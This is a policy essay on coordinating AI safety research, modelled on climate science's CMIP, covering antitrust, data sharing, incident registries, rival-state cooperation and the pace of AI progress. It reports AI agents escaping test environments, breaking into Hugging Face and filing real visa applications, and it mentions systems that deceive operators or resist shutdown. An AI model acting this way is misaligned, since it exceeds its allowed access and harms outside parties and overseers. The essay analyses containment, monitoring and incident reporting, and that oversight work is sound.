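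Antitrust law hinders discussion of research less than Amodei's request suggests. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, which the statement distinguished from sharing prices, output or strategic plans.

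OpenAI seems to have reached the same view. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't see the need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

How risky an agreement is depends on its details. If a committee publishes a list of neglected problems and each company decides for itself what to do, the risk should be small, particularly when most of the committee's members come from universities and it publishes its minutes. Suppose instead that three companies agree to divide the problems between them and promise not to release new agents until all three have finished. Dividing the work might be defensible as joint research, but the promise restricts what they sell.

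The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection under antitrust law. It makes courts weigh a venture's benefits against any harm to competition, and companies that notify the government in advance face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this protection is only partial for agreements to slow development.

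Companies' lawyers may still be cautious, because the rules are unsettled. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy American systems. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort to attach an exemption to defence legislation. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited lawyers and other contributors to debate it.

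Mondaq advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, share as little sensitive information as possible and keep making their own decisions. A committee modelled on WCRP could easily follow this advice because it can't make decisions for anyone, but a company could ignore the committee for the same reason. Antitrust law probably wouldn't stop such a committee from working, but it would make the committee harder to strengthen.

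### What could make companies listen

A regulator could give a committee's work some force. If the law required every frontier developer to test for a certain danger, somebody would have to define a good test, and companies would want to know how to pass it. Research on that danger would then be useful to their products.

Anthropic has proposed a draft law that would make developers test their most advanced models, report what they find and have independent evaluators check them, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over US$1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

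If Congress passed this, companies would have a strong reason to improve their tests for those three dangers, and they might take researchers away from other subjects to do it. A committee could help by publishing the best available protocols and pointing out serious problems the law did not cover. But a committee that waited for legislation might wait a long time, because Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October and a rival bill was already in the House of Representatives.

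Researchers also care what their peers think. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* observes that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories. Someone who may want a university job later has a reason to work on questions that other scientists respect, and to publish the answers. CMIP benefited from a similar motive when it became an event in which every modelling group wanted to appear.

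This probably works better on individuals than on companies. A researcher can choose an admired topic for a side project, but a large safety experiment needs computing power that a manager has to approve. More than 1,100 researchers at leading developers signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI down because they couldn't slow the industry down themselves.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could give a committee a more direct route to company leaders. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of checks they agreed to: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest.

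They also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. So a coordinating programme would not have to persuade most of the leading American developers to hold this kind of meeting, because they have already promised to attend.

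These meetings could change research even though their subject is standards. Outside auditors need a method for judging whether a company's monitoring works, and good methods barely exist for some of the newer risks. If the companies agreed that they needed such a method, a committee could offer a research plan and find university groups to help. This division of labour would be useful because the companies know which controls they use, and outsiders have less incentive to approve them.

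The accord could also have no effect. It isn't legally enforceable, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as an invitation to companies to police themselves. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, and no foreign developer took part. The companies may also prefer standards that they already meet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the measures might later become law. That possibility gives the signatories a reason to take the meetings seriously, but also a reason to keep the standards easy.

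A committee is therefore most likely to influence company research on measurement and auditing, where companies have promised some work and may soon be required to do it. It would have much less influence over research that brings no legal or commercial benefit.

### Should the field agree on priorities yet?

A committee with real power might still do harm if it chose the wrong priorities. AI safety researchers disagree about which dangers matter most and how to deal with them. Some mainly want models to do what people ask. Others worry about systems that deceive their operators or resist being switched off. A third group thinks talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening, such as bias and the treatment of the workers who help train models.

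Climate scientists argue too, but they agree on the physics that makes carbon dioxide warm the planet. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how an advanced AI system acquires its goals. If a committee settled on one approach now, it could direct students, money and computing power to the wrong one, and researchers with other ideas would find it harder to get jobs.

A simple example shows how large this loss could be. Suppose there are five approaches to a problem and only one can work. Researchers give the most popular approach a 40 per cent chance of being the right one and each of the others 15 per cent. Ten teams work on the problem, and each team using the right approach has a 30 per cent chance of solving it, independently of the others.

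| How the ten teams divide | Chance that someone solves the problem |
|---|---|
| All ten on the popular approach | 39% |
| Eight on the popular approach, one each on two others | 47% |
| Two on each approach | 51% |
| Four on the popular approach, then two, two, one and one | 55% |

The first figure, for example, is the 40 per cent chance that the popular approach is right, multiplied by the 97 per cent chance that at least one of ten teams would then succeed. Although the popular approach is the most promising, putting all ten teams on it is the worst of these options, because the tenth team adds almost nothing to the chance of success, while the first team on a neglected approach adds a good deal.

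If researchers left to themselves tend to crowd into fashionable topics, as in the second row, a committee could help by moving a few of them elsewhere. It would do harm if it persuaded the last two teams to join the majority. The numbers are invented, and real approaches often overlap or need many teams before they produce anything. But the example shows that setting priorities doesn't have to make research converge, and that a committee can use them to make the field more varied.

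Some evidence suggests that useful topics get too little attention. *Whose Safety?* found that 30 of 3,307 papers on safety or ethics at the four machine-learning venues that publish most safety research focused on racial harm, which is less than 1 per cent. Research on racial harm has stayed mostly at the three specialist ethics venues, where safety researchers rarely publish. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also treats safety and ethics researchers as divided. It built its collection of safety papers partly from a list of 35 laboratories that includes companies, non-profits, university centres and the UK institute.

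A small share doesn't prove neglect, since nobody knows what the right share is. But here the people who understand the harm and the people who train the models publish in different places, so even good work may not reach those who could use it. A committee with members from both groups could help with this fairly cheaply.

Two teams that unknowingly do the same experiment may waste money, but their results also serve as a check on each other. In a young field with unreliable tests, some of this duplication is worth paying for. The waste is greater when several companies privately make the same discovery or mistake and none of them tells the others.

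The case for waiting is therefore a strong argument against a single ranked agenda, but only a weak one against a body that looks for gaps. The Alignment Project has chosen fairly well by this standard, since its first 60 grants went to fields as different as economics, mathematics and cognitive science. The Singapore Consensus also leaves room for rival approaches, though mainly because it is broad enough to include almost any approach.

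A committee would need to know what companies were studying before it could find gaps in their research. It could ask each developer how many people it had working on each of twenty broad problems, keep the individual answers confidential and publish only the totals. Suppose the six signatories of the accord reported a total of 150 people testing for cyberattacks and four studying how groups of agents behave together. Public funders would then know where another £5 million might do the most good, and no company would have had to change its plans or reveal them to a rival.

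## What could companies and rival governments share?

Companies could probably give a committee their staff numbers without much harm. Records of what their models did in a test, or of how an agent escaped from a test environment, would be harder to get. Climate modellers routinely share much more than this, partly because their data are harmless and partly because CMIP asks for only one part of their work.

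### How climate modellers share

When a modelling centre finishes its CMIP runs, it publishes the results through the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), an international network of computers that store climate data. Data nodes hold the files, while index nodes hold the metadata, which describe each file and let people search for it. According to CMIP, a researcher can search the whole archive from one web page.

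Researchers originally had to get CMIP data from a single site. As the datasets grew, the organisers spread them across more sites, and about 20 now keep copies of some or all of the data, according to *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation* (2024).

Besides uploading their files, modelling groups in CMIP7 have to give priority to 135 basic variables, document every simulation and correct any errors found after publication. Users can report errors too. Moderators review each report and pass it to the modelling group if necessary.

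The licences for CMIP data have become looser. According to DKRZ's *Licenses and Citation*, CMIP6 data came under one of two licences, one of which ruled out commercial use. In October 2022 the CMIP panel announced a licence that allows any use with credit, as reported in Earth System Science Data's *CMIP products' licence updated to CC BY 4.0* (2022). CMIP requires users of CMIP7 data to cite the data's producers, so that the producers can show their funders what the work achieved.

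Licences do little to control data that anyone can copy. Many research groups made local copies of earlier CMIP data and let colleagues use them. CMIP calls these colleagues "dark users" because nobody knows how many there are, and says most of them may never have seen the terms of use. This does little damage when the data are simulated rainfall, but an AI programme couldn't rely on the same kind of licence to keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it.

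The archive also rests on an informal arrangement, and in April 2026 ESGF still had no formal agreement with WCRP or CMIP. WCRP reports that the Joint Scientific Committee asked its staff and CMIP's leaders to pursue a possible memorandum covering the archive's governance and long-term support. The participants have been able to rely on goodwill so far, probably because they have little to fear from each other. AI companies would want a contract before sharing anything.

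A centre can take part in CMIP by sharing the temperatures and rainfall its model simulated, without publishing the model's code. The nearest equivalent to this output in AI is a transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. A test score is more like a global average temperature, which is useful but leaves out most of what happened. The AI model's weights correspond to the climate model itself.

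If AI companies followed CMIP's example, they would publish transcripts and keep their weights private. This is a reasonable starting point, but some things are easier to share than transcripts.

### Test methods and results

Test methods are the easiest material to share because people outside the companies write many of them. The UK's institute built testing software called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation built a similar package called Moonshot. The Network used both in its first joint exercise, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

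Sharing a method still has drawbacks. Test questions can leak, and methods designed to get the best possible performance out of a model can also improve a product. For example, testers and users once got better answers by telling models to "think step by step", and developers later built that instruction into some of their reasoning models. A programme could publish its software and scoring rules but give the most sensitive questions only to approved testers.

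Test results are harder to get. Developers hold the results of their own tests, and government institutes hold the results of tests they run under agreements with developers. A bad result can hurt a company's sales or help someone sue it, and a detailed one may help attackers find a model's weaknesses.

The UK institute publishes general findings. For example, the UK government says AI systems now do better than PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry. The institute has also published some work on named models, including a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5. But the government doesn't always say which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether it had received early access to the latest models from four American developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that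 the government "does not give a running commentary" on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

This makes the published results harder to interpret. Suppose an institute tests ten models, finds serious faults in five and publishes reports on only four of the ten. Readers can't tell whether those four were typical, unusually good or just the ones whose developers agreed to publication. A programme could ask testers to register each test before they run it and later record whether they published the result. The developer's name could stay confidential for a time. This would be a much smaller burden than publishing everything and would at least show how many results were missing.

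### Transcripts

Test transcripts are the most useful material for other researchers. In the Network's first exercise, three institutes found out why their scores differed by reading the model's answers together. Whoever runs a test normally has the transcripts, and the developer may have them too if the model ran on its servers.

Storage would be easy. In the hacking tests of July 2025, an agent could process up to 5 million tokens on each attempt. At about four characters per token, that is at most 20 megabytes of text per attempt, or 20 gigabytes for a thousand attempts. The CMIP6 archive is roughly 800,000 times as large.

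Transcripts are difficult to share because of what they contain. The record of a break-in could help attackers, and a transcript of a biology test might include the dangerous answer the test was meant to elicit. Even harmless transcripts could help a competitor train its own model.

One solution is to sort the material by subject before releasing it. Transcripts about flattery or false statements could go into an open archive like ESGF. For transcripts about hacking or biology, the programme could publish the scores and a summary, and let approved researchers read the full text on a computer that the holder controls. The researchers could then check the grader's work for mistakes without keeping a copy.

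Somebody would have to decide who counts as an approved researcher, and that decision could become very political. A scientist in Beijing can download the same climate simulations as one in Boston. If an AI programme let the Boston scientist read its hacking transcripts but refused the one in Beijing, it would be hard to call the programme global. If it admitted both, American companies might stop contributing.

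The programme could start by requiring participants to share the harmless transcripts. WCRP's new project on rain and snow similarly plans to require data sharing from the activities it endorses. Companies that wanted to appear in a well-known comparison might accept this, but transcripts of the most worrying behaviour would stay out of the public archive.

### Incident reports

After an AI agent breaks into somebody else's system, the developer and the victim each have part of the evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face could study what the intruders had done to its systems, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been told to do. With an agreed place to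 report such incidents, the two companies might have worked out what happened sooner.

Developers have obvious reasons to say as little as possible. A report could lead to a lawsuit, frighten customers or reveal an unfixed weakness. In 2026, Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents with its test agents but didn't name the systems involved. A State Department official supplied some of the missing detail. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, none of which the department processed.

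Existing public databases are a poor substitute for such reports. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these databases rely on news articles, so they miss anything companies keep quiet. They can also include entries that are hardly incidents. One entry in the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is *Scientists and Nobel Laureates Warn of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urge Global Regulation* (2025), which records a public warning rather than something an AI system did.

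On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents, CNA reported. The body would also set standards for containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. The scientists want developers to begin testing advanced models on computers with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight. They think voluntary promises from companies are not enough.

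Under their proposal, developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, said the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has suggested a similar idea, a "technology stability board" that would handle incident reports and also regulate testing and releases.

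Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of a threat to human existence. The signatories partly agree about the cause, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But his view is a weak argument against a registry. Engineers can usually fix engineering failures once they know about them, so sharing reports may help most with these incidents.

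Another group of scientists had already proposed in 2024 that countries set up national AI authorities to respond to incidents and cooperate with each other, Fortune (2024) reported. The US government has since started to act. On 9 October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must report security incidents. It described this as a national security duty, but hasn't said how it will check compliance or punish companies that fail to report. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said a week later that working out a reporting process was a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force's recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027.

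A body modelled on WCRP couldn't force anyone to report incidents, but it could define what counts as one and design the reporting form. The visa applications show why a shared definition is needed. An AI model that was supposed to be taking a test was filling in real government forms, though nobody broke into the State Department's systems. If one company counts this as an incident and another doesn't, the more honest company will look more dangerous.

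Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on a common definition so that countries can connect their national systems. They add that the rules would have to specify how serious an incident must be before a developer reports it, and who gets which information. CMIP's error reports suggest that victims and independent researchers should also be able to file reports, since a developer may be the last to notice what its agents have done.

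Even with a good form, companies might prefer to read others' reports and keep their own to themselves. Suppose ten companies use test environments with the same fault, and it causes an accident at one of them. If that company reports the fault and the others fix it in time, they avoid having the same accident. But the company that reports gets the bad publicity, while the other nine get most of the benefit.

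A confidential registry could deal with this by letting companies see others' reports only if they file their own. A public registry removes that incentive to file, because everyone can read it. The signatories' plan to publish the reports eventually is good for public accountability, but it makes the registry more dependent on a legal duty to report. Delaying publication by perhaps six months might preserve some of the benefit of membership and would give companies time to repair the reported faults.

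### Access and weights

Giving testers access to a model is a bigger commitment than sharing a report, because the developer can't know what the testers will find. Access also takes up engineers' time and can reveal trade secrets. But the developer can withdraw it, which makes it easier to grant.

This kind of access exists mostly through voluntary agreements with governments. By May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The UK institute has long-standing arrangements too. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic worked with both institutes on their models' safeguards in 2025, and how developers provided deep access to their systems. The two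 institutes had agreed in April 2024 to share access to models with each other.

Model weights are the hardest thing to share. Most of a developer's spending goes into producing them, and the developer can't take them back once someone has a copy. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A coordinating programme is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to share them.

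A programme may not need any company's permission to study the insides of models, because researchers can use open-weight ones, which are getting closer to the best proprietary models. UK AISI tested two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. They did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Access to models about half a year behind on this measure would suit research on how models work in general, but it would be less useful for studying a new danger that appears first in a proprietary model.

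### When a government controls the access

Events in 2026 showed that a company's consent may not be enough. In June, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US government issued an order that envisaged companies voluntarily letting it preview the most advanced models before any other trusted partner. Later that month, it temporarily stopped Anthropic from offering two new models to foreign users.

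Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give the UK institute access to it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

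Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partner countries. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

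On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, and Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credits a recent summit with King Charles III for helping bring ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

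The known damage was small. The institute missed Mythos 5.1, but it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The request was also for the United States to go first, not for Britain to be shut out permanently. But the order matters when models come out every few months. If an American review takes three weeks and the company releases the model after two, British testers have no chance to find problems before release.

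If this can happen to a close ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, an international programme based in Geneva should expect worse treatment. A programme that depended on models from American companies could lose access to them whenever the White House changed its policy.

One way round this might be to copy CMIP, in which each centre runs its own model and shares only the results. An AI programme could send its test to the American institute, which would run it on the American models and return the scores and any transcripts that were safe to release. Britain, Japan and others could do the same with the models they had access to.

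The weakness is that other countries would need some assurance that the institute had tested the model it claimed to have tested and had reported all the results. Climate modellers have little reason to cheat in this way, but a government whose companies dominate the market might.

### Where rivals could work together

Trust is a much greater problem between the United States and China. Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including Bengio and researchers from Oxford, Stanford and RAND, asked which kinds of technical safety research such rivals could do together without harming themselves. None of the 22 is affiliated with a Chinese institution, so their paper is better evidence of what worries Western experts than of what China would accept.

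They consider four risks. The first is that joint work could improve AI capabilities for everyone, including people a country would rather not help. It could also help a rival catch up with the leading country, even if it didn't advance the frontier. It could expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid from hackers. Finally, a rival could use the project to do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

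They then apply these risks to four areas of research:

| Area | Why cooperation might be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about an AI system) | Checks can cover only facts that each side has agreed to declare | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival hides a backdoor in the checking tool |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and good practice) | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies |
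| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Each side can see how others use a shared system | The same equipment can help to build more powerful or harmful models |
| Evaluations | Measuring a model doesn't in itself improve it | Testers reveal ways to bring out dangerous abilities, or gain privileged access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't rule out cooperation in the harder areas. Joint work on whether models produce false or biased statements, for example, would reveal little of military value.

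They view verification favourably because it means confirming a claim rather than discovering something new. If China declares how much computing power it used to train a model, an inspector only has to check that number. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The comparison is fair, but the technology for verifying AI is much less mature. They say that methods for verifying the use of computing hardware are at an early stage, and that existing methods for proving a system safe can't yet handle language models.

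Incident reporting is a good test of their rating for protocols. A shared definition of an incident would not make anyone's model more capable, help a rival catch up or require access to anyone's computers. A country might try to word the definition to exclude its own military systems, but the others would notice. The rating seems right for a shared reporting form. It is less convincing for a completed report, which could describe an unfixed security flaw in a government network. Rivals could agree on the form, keep most completed reports private and exchange only those about incidents that affected both of them.

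At the other end, a joint test of hacking ability does badly on nearly every criterion. The testers would have to show each other how to get the most out of a model, and realistic tasks might resemble the systems that each country wants to protect. The White House's request fits this, since officials wanted to secure American systems before even a friendly government received the models. Yet the UK, the EU and Australia ran hacking tests together in 2025, using public tasks and comparing test settings. This suggests that the risk depends as much on the test material as on the subject, though allies could accept such tests more easily than rivals.

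Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits of working together in each area, which limits how useful their ranking is to a coordinating programme. A project can be safe and still fail because neither side gains enough from it to make the effort.

### Why rivals shared the weather

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather observations through most of the Cold War. Both belonged to WMO, whose members sent each other readings from weather stations and ships. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research campaign, scientists set up data centres in both countries so that each would have copies of the data. In 1962, a few months before the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries agreed to exchange data from weather satellites. The Global Atmospheric Research Programme, WCRP's predecessor, began in 1967 and in 1974 brought American and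 Soviet ships together in the tropical Atlantic for a large field experiment run from Senegal.

They did this because each needed the other's observations. Weather outside the tropics mostly moves from west to east, so Soviet forecasters wanted to know what was happening over western Europe and the Atlantic, and American forecasters wanted readings from Asia and the Pacific. Forecasting a week ahead takes data from much of the globe, though nearby stations can be enough for the next day. Neither country could have put weather stations all over the other's territory, however much it spent.

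The exchange was also fairly low-risk and easy to check. Governments had kept weather reports secret during the Second World War because enemy bombers could use them, but in peacetime the benefit of better forecasts outweighed the risk. A false reading from one station would often have looked odd next to readings from nearby stations. And if one side had stopped sending data, the other could have done the same.

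In AI, sharing incident reports offers the most similar gain. An agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a computer in Shanghai, and the victim may have evidence that the developer lacks. Neither side can get the other's evidence by spending more on its own research. The United States and China could arrange such an exchange through their existing government dialogue on AI. Sharing the work of language testing offers a smaller gain of the same kind, because people who know a language and its culture can better judge whether an answer in that language is harmful.

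Other useful sharing could go in only one direction. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It didn't need Soviet designs in return, because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war that destroyed both countries. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

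A better way of containing AI agents might also be suitable for sharing. If an American company found a reliable method, the United States would be safer if Chinese developers used it too. A coordinating programme could publish the method and organise independent checks that it works. Sharing would fail if the method also made agents more capable, or if explaining it revealed how the company's best model worked.

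For most other material, the need isn't mutual. The United States can test the leading American models at home, and its researchers can already download Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese researchers can't download the best American ones. An exchange of model access would therefore give China much more than it gave the United States, and American officials would have little reason to agree to it. The Cold War weather exchange didn't have this problem, because a country that led in satellites and computers still needed air pressure readings from Siberia.

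## Could the programme keep pace with AI?

Climate modellers can wait years for each other's results because the physics of the climate stays the same in the meantime, whereas Cold War weather forecasters needed each other's readings within hours. AI systems would keep changing while an AI programme's committees met to coordinate research on them.

### How long a CMIP cycle takes

CMIP6 took about eight years from its first planning workshop to its use in an IPCC report. CMIP7's Assessment Fast Track, the smaller group of experiments meant for the next assessment, should take a little over four and a half years.

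| Step | CMIP6 | CMIP7's fast track |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 2013 | September 2023 |
| Organisers choose the experiments | 2015 | March 2024 |
| Design paper | 2016 | 2025 |
| Archive starts taking data | 2018 | June 2026 |
| First IPCC report to use the results | 2021 | April or May 2028, if governments agree |

Consultation took up much of CMIP6's time. As Durack and colleagues recount, the organisers invited proposals for sub-projects in April 2014 and reviewed the revised versions in the summer of 2015. They had started early to spare the modelling centres a last-minute rush, even though in 2013 nobody knew whether there would be a sixth IPCC assessment.

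Choosing the fast-track experiments was much quicker. According to CMIP, a task team proposed a first set in September 2023, consulted the modelling centres and the wider community, and made its final recommendation six months later.

The practical work has been slower. The project office's log, *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (CMIP IPO, 2026), records an unexplained jump in the ozone data that centres feed into their models. In February 2026 CMIP's leaders advised centres using these data to repeat their baseline and historical runs if they could. The opening of the archive then slipped from 11 May to early June.

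Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Guest post*, expected the first data by the summer and recommended that centres publish most of the rest by the end of the year. Other scientists then have to analyse the data and get papers through peer review in time for the IPCC's authors to use them. At WCRP's April 2026 meeting, participants worried that journals were too slow for this. The Joint Scientific Committee agreed to help CMIP's leaders issue a statement about the problem, though a statement may not speed up peer review much.

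Nobody knows the exact deadline either. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In December they postponed the decision again, to a session in March 2027 (dpa-AFX, *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*). The uncertainty is smaller for CMIP, because all four timetables still under discussion in October put the report on physical science in April or May 2028 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

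### How fast AI moves

METR's main measure of AI progress is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours.

Recent estimates from UK AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. If length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* months. With *d* at four, the delays in this kind of work look like this:

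| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | | 2.8 times |
| 7 months | The Network's guidance, from meeting to launch | 3.4 times |
| 12 months | | 8 times |
| 18 months | AIMIP, from proposal to first results | 23 times |
| 36 months | CMIP6, from planning workshop to design paper | 512 times |

An AI programme that copied CMIP6's timetable could start planning when models managed one-hour tasks and publish its design when they managed tasks of about three working months, so it would probably have designed the wrong tests.

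The doubling time is uncertain, and small changes to it have a large effect on annual growth. METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2024 was 89 days, which would mean about 17-fold growth in a year. The seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025 would mean only about threefold growth. A model that can do tasks eight times as long also isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. But even a seven-month doubling time would be awkward for a programme that reviews its science plans every five years.

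It is also getting harder to tell which rate is right, because the measure has reached its limit. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

Longer tasks take a lot of work to make, because testers need to know how long people take to complete them. If three experts each spent 40 hours on each of 50 tasks, that would be 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person. This work is well suited to pooling, because ten institutes could each supply five tasks.

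Benchmarks also become obsolete quickly. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems across the whole test. By September, three months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98 per cent on the corrected tier, and Epoch declared it saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

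The leading models can be overtaken even sooner. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. They shared first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, until Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, overtook them.

### When a result is too old

The acceptable delay for a joint test depends on who needs the result. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs it within weeks. A hospital choosing between models already on sale could probably wait a month or two. Someone who wants to know whether AI graders can be trusted in Japanese could wait a year.

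Suppose a developer replaces its best model every four months. If a joint test starts on the day of release and takes seven months, the results arrive three months after the model has been replaced. The Network took at least ten months to release the full results of its February 2025 language exercise, which came out in 2026.

Late results can still be useful, because people keep using old models. A business may have built a product around one, and both models in the language exercise were open-weight, so their developers can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. But a programme that regularly reported this late would have little influence on what developers release.

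Findings about models in general can stay useful much longer than findings about one model. Brown, Bischof and colleagues reviewed the errors that have persisted through successive phases of CMIP in *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*. For example, several generations of models have made parts of the Southern Ocean too warm, which researchers blame mainly on faults in how the models represent clouds and ocean circulation. The models have changed a great deal, but modellers today can still use what earlier researchers learned about this error.

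Some of the Network's findings could last in the same way. A difference in prompts or answer limits can distort a comparison whichever model is being tested, and the formula for a margin of error won't change. Findings about how AI systems fail are less certain to last. AI graders have been too lenient, for example, but a developer could train a better one. So the programme should recheck its findings about failures every so often.

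Even findings about test settings can become outdated. Doubling the text limit barely helped the agents in the July 2025 hacking tests, but it might help a newer agent that can keep working on a problem for longer. If testers kept the old limit because the Network had found that raising it made little difference, they could underestimate what the new agent can do.

### What faster designs give up

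CMIP7's fast track saves time by including only experiments that CMIP's organisers judged critical for assessments, while 40 sub-project groups pursue their own questions on their own timetables. Dingley and colleagues add that CMIP asked centres to run the highest and one of the lowest emissions scenarios first, so that people who study floods, crops or ice sheets could start early. The drawbacks are that scientists with less urgent questions have to wait, and that the IPCC's needs have even more influence over what the centres do first.

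The Rapid Evaluation Framework is software that saves time after model runs have finished. It automatically compares a model's output with observations and shows the results on a public website. Before choosing what it should check, its developers surveyed 47 people from the climate modelling community, and three-quarters were very positive about it. Brown and colleagues report that respondents preferred simple checks that could be ready quickly, since checks that combine many variables are more prone to error.

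The framework can quickly show that a model's ocean is too warm, but somebody still has to find out why. The European Space Agency, which hosts CMIP's project office, calls the framework a starting point for deeper study. The framework also needs observations to compare the climate models with, and AI testers mostly lack such observations for the worst harms.

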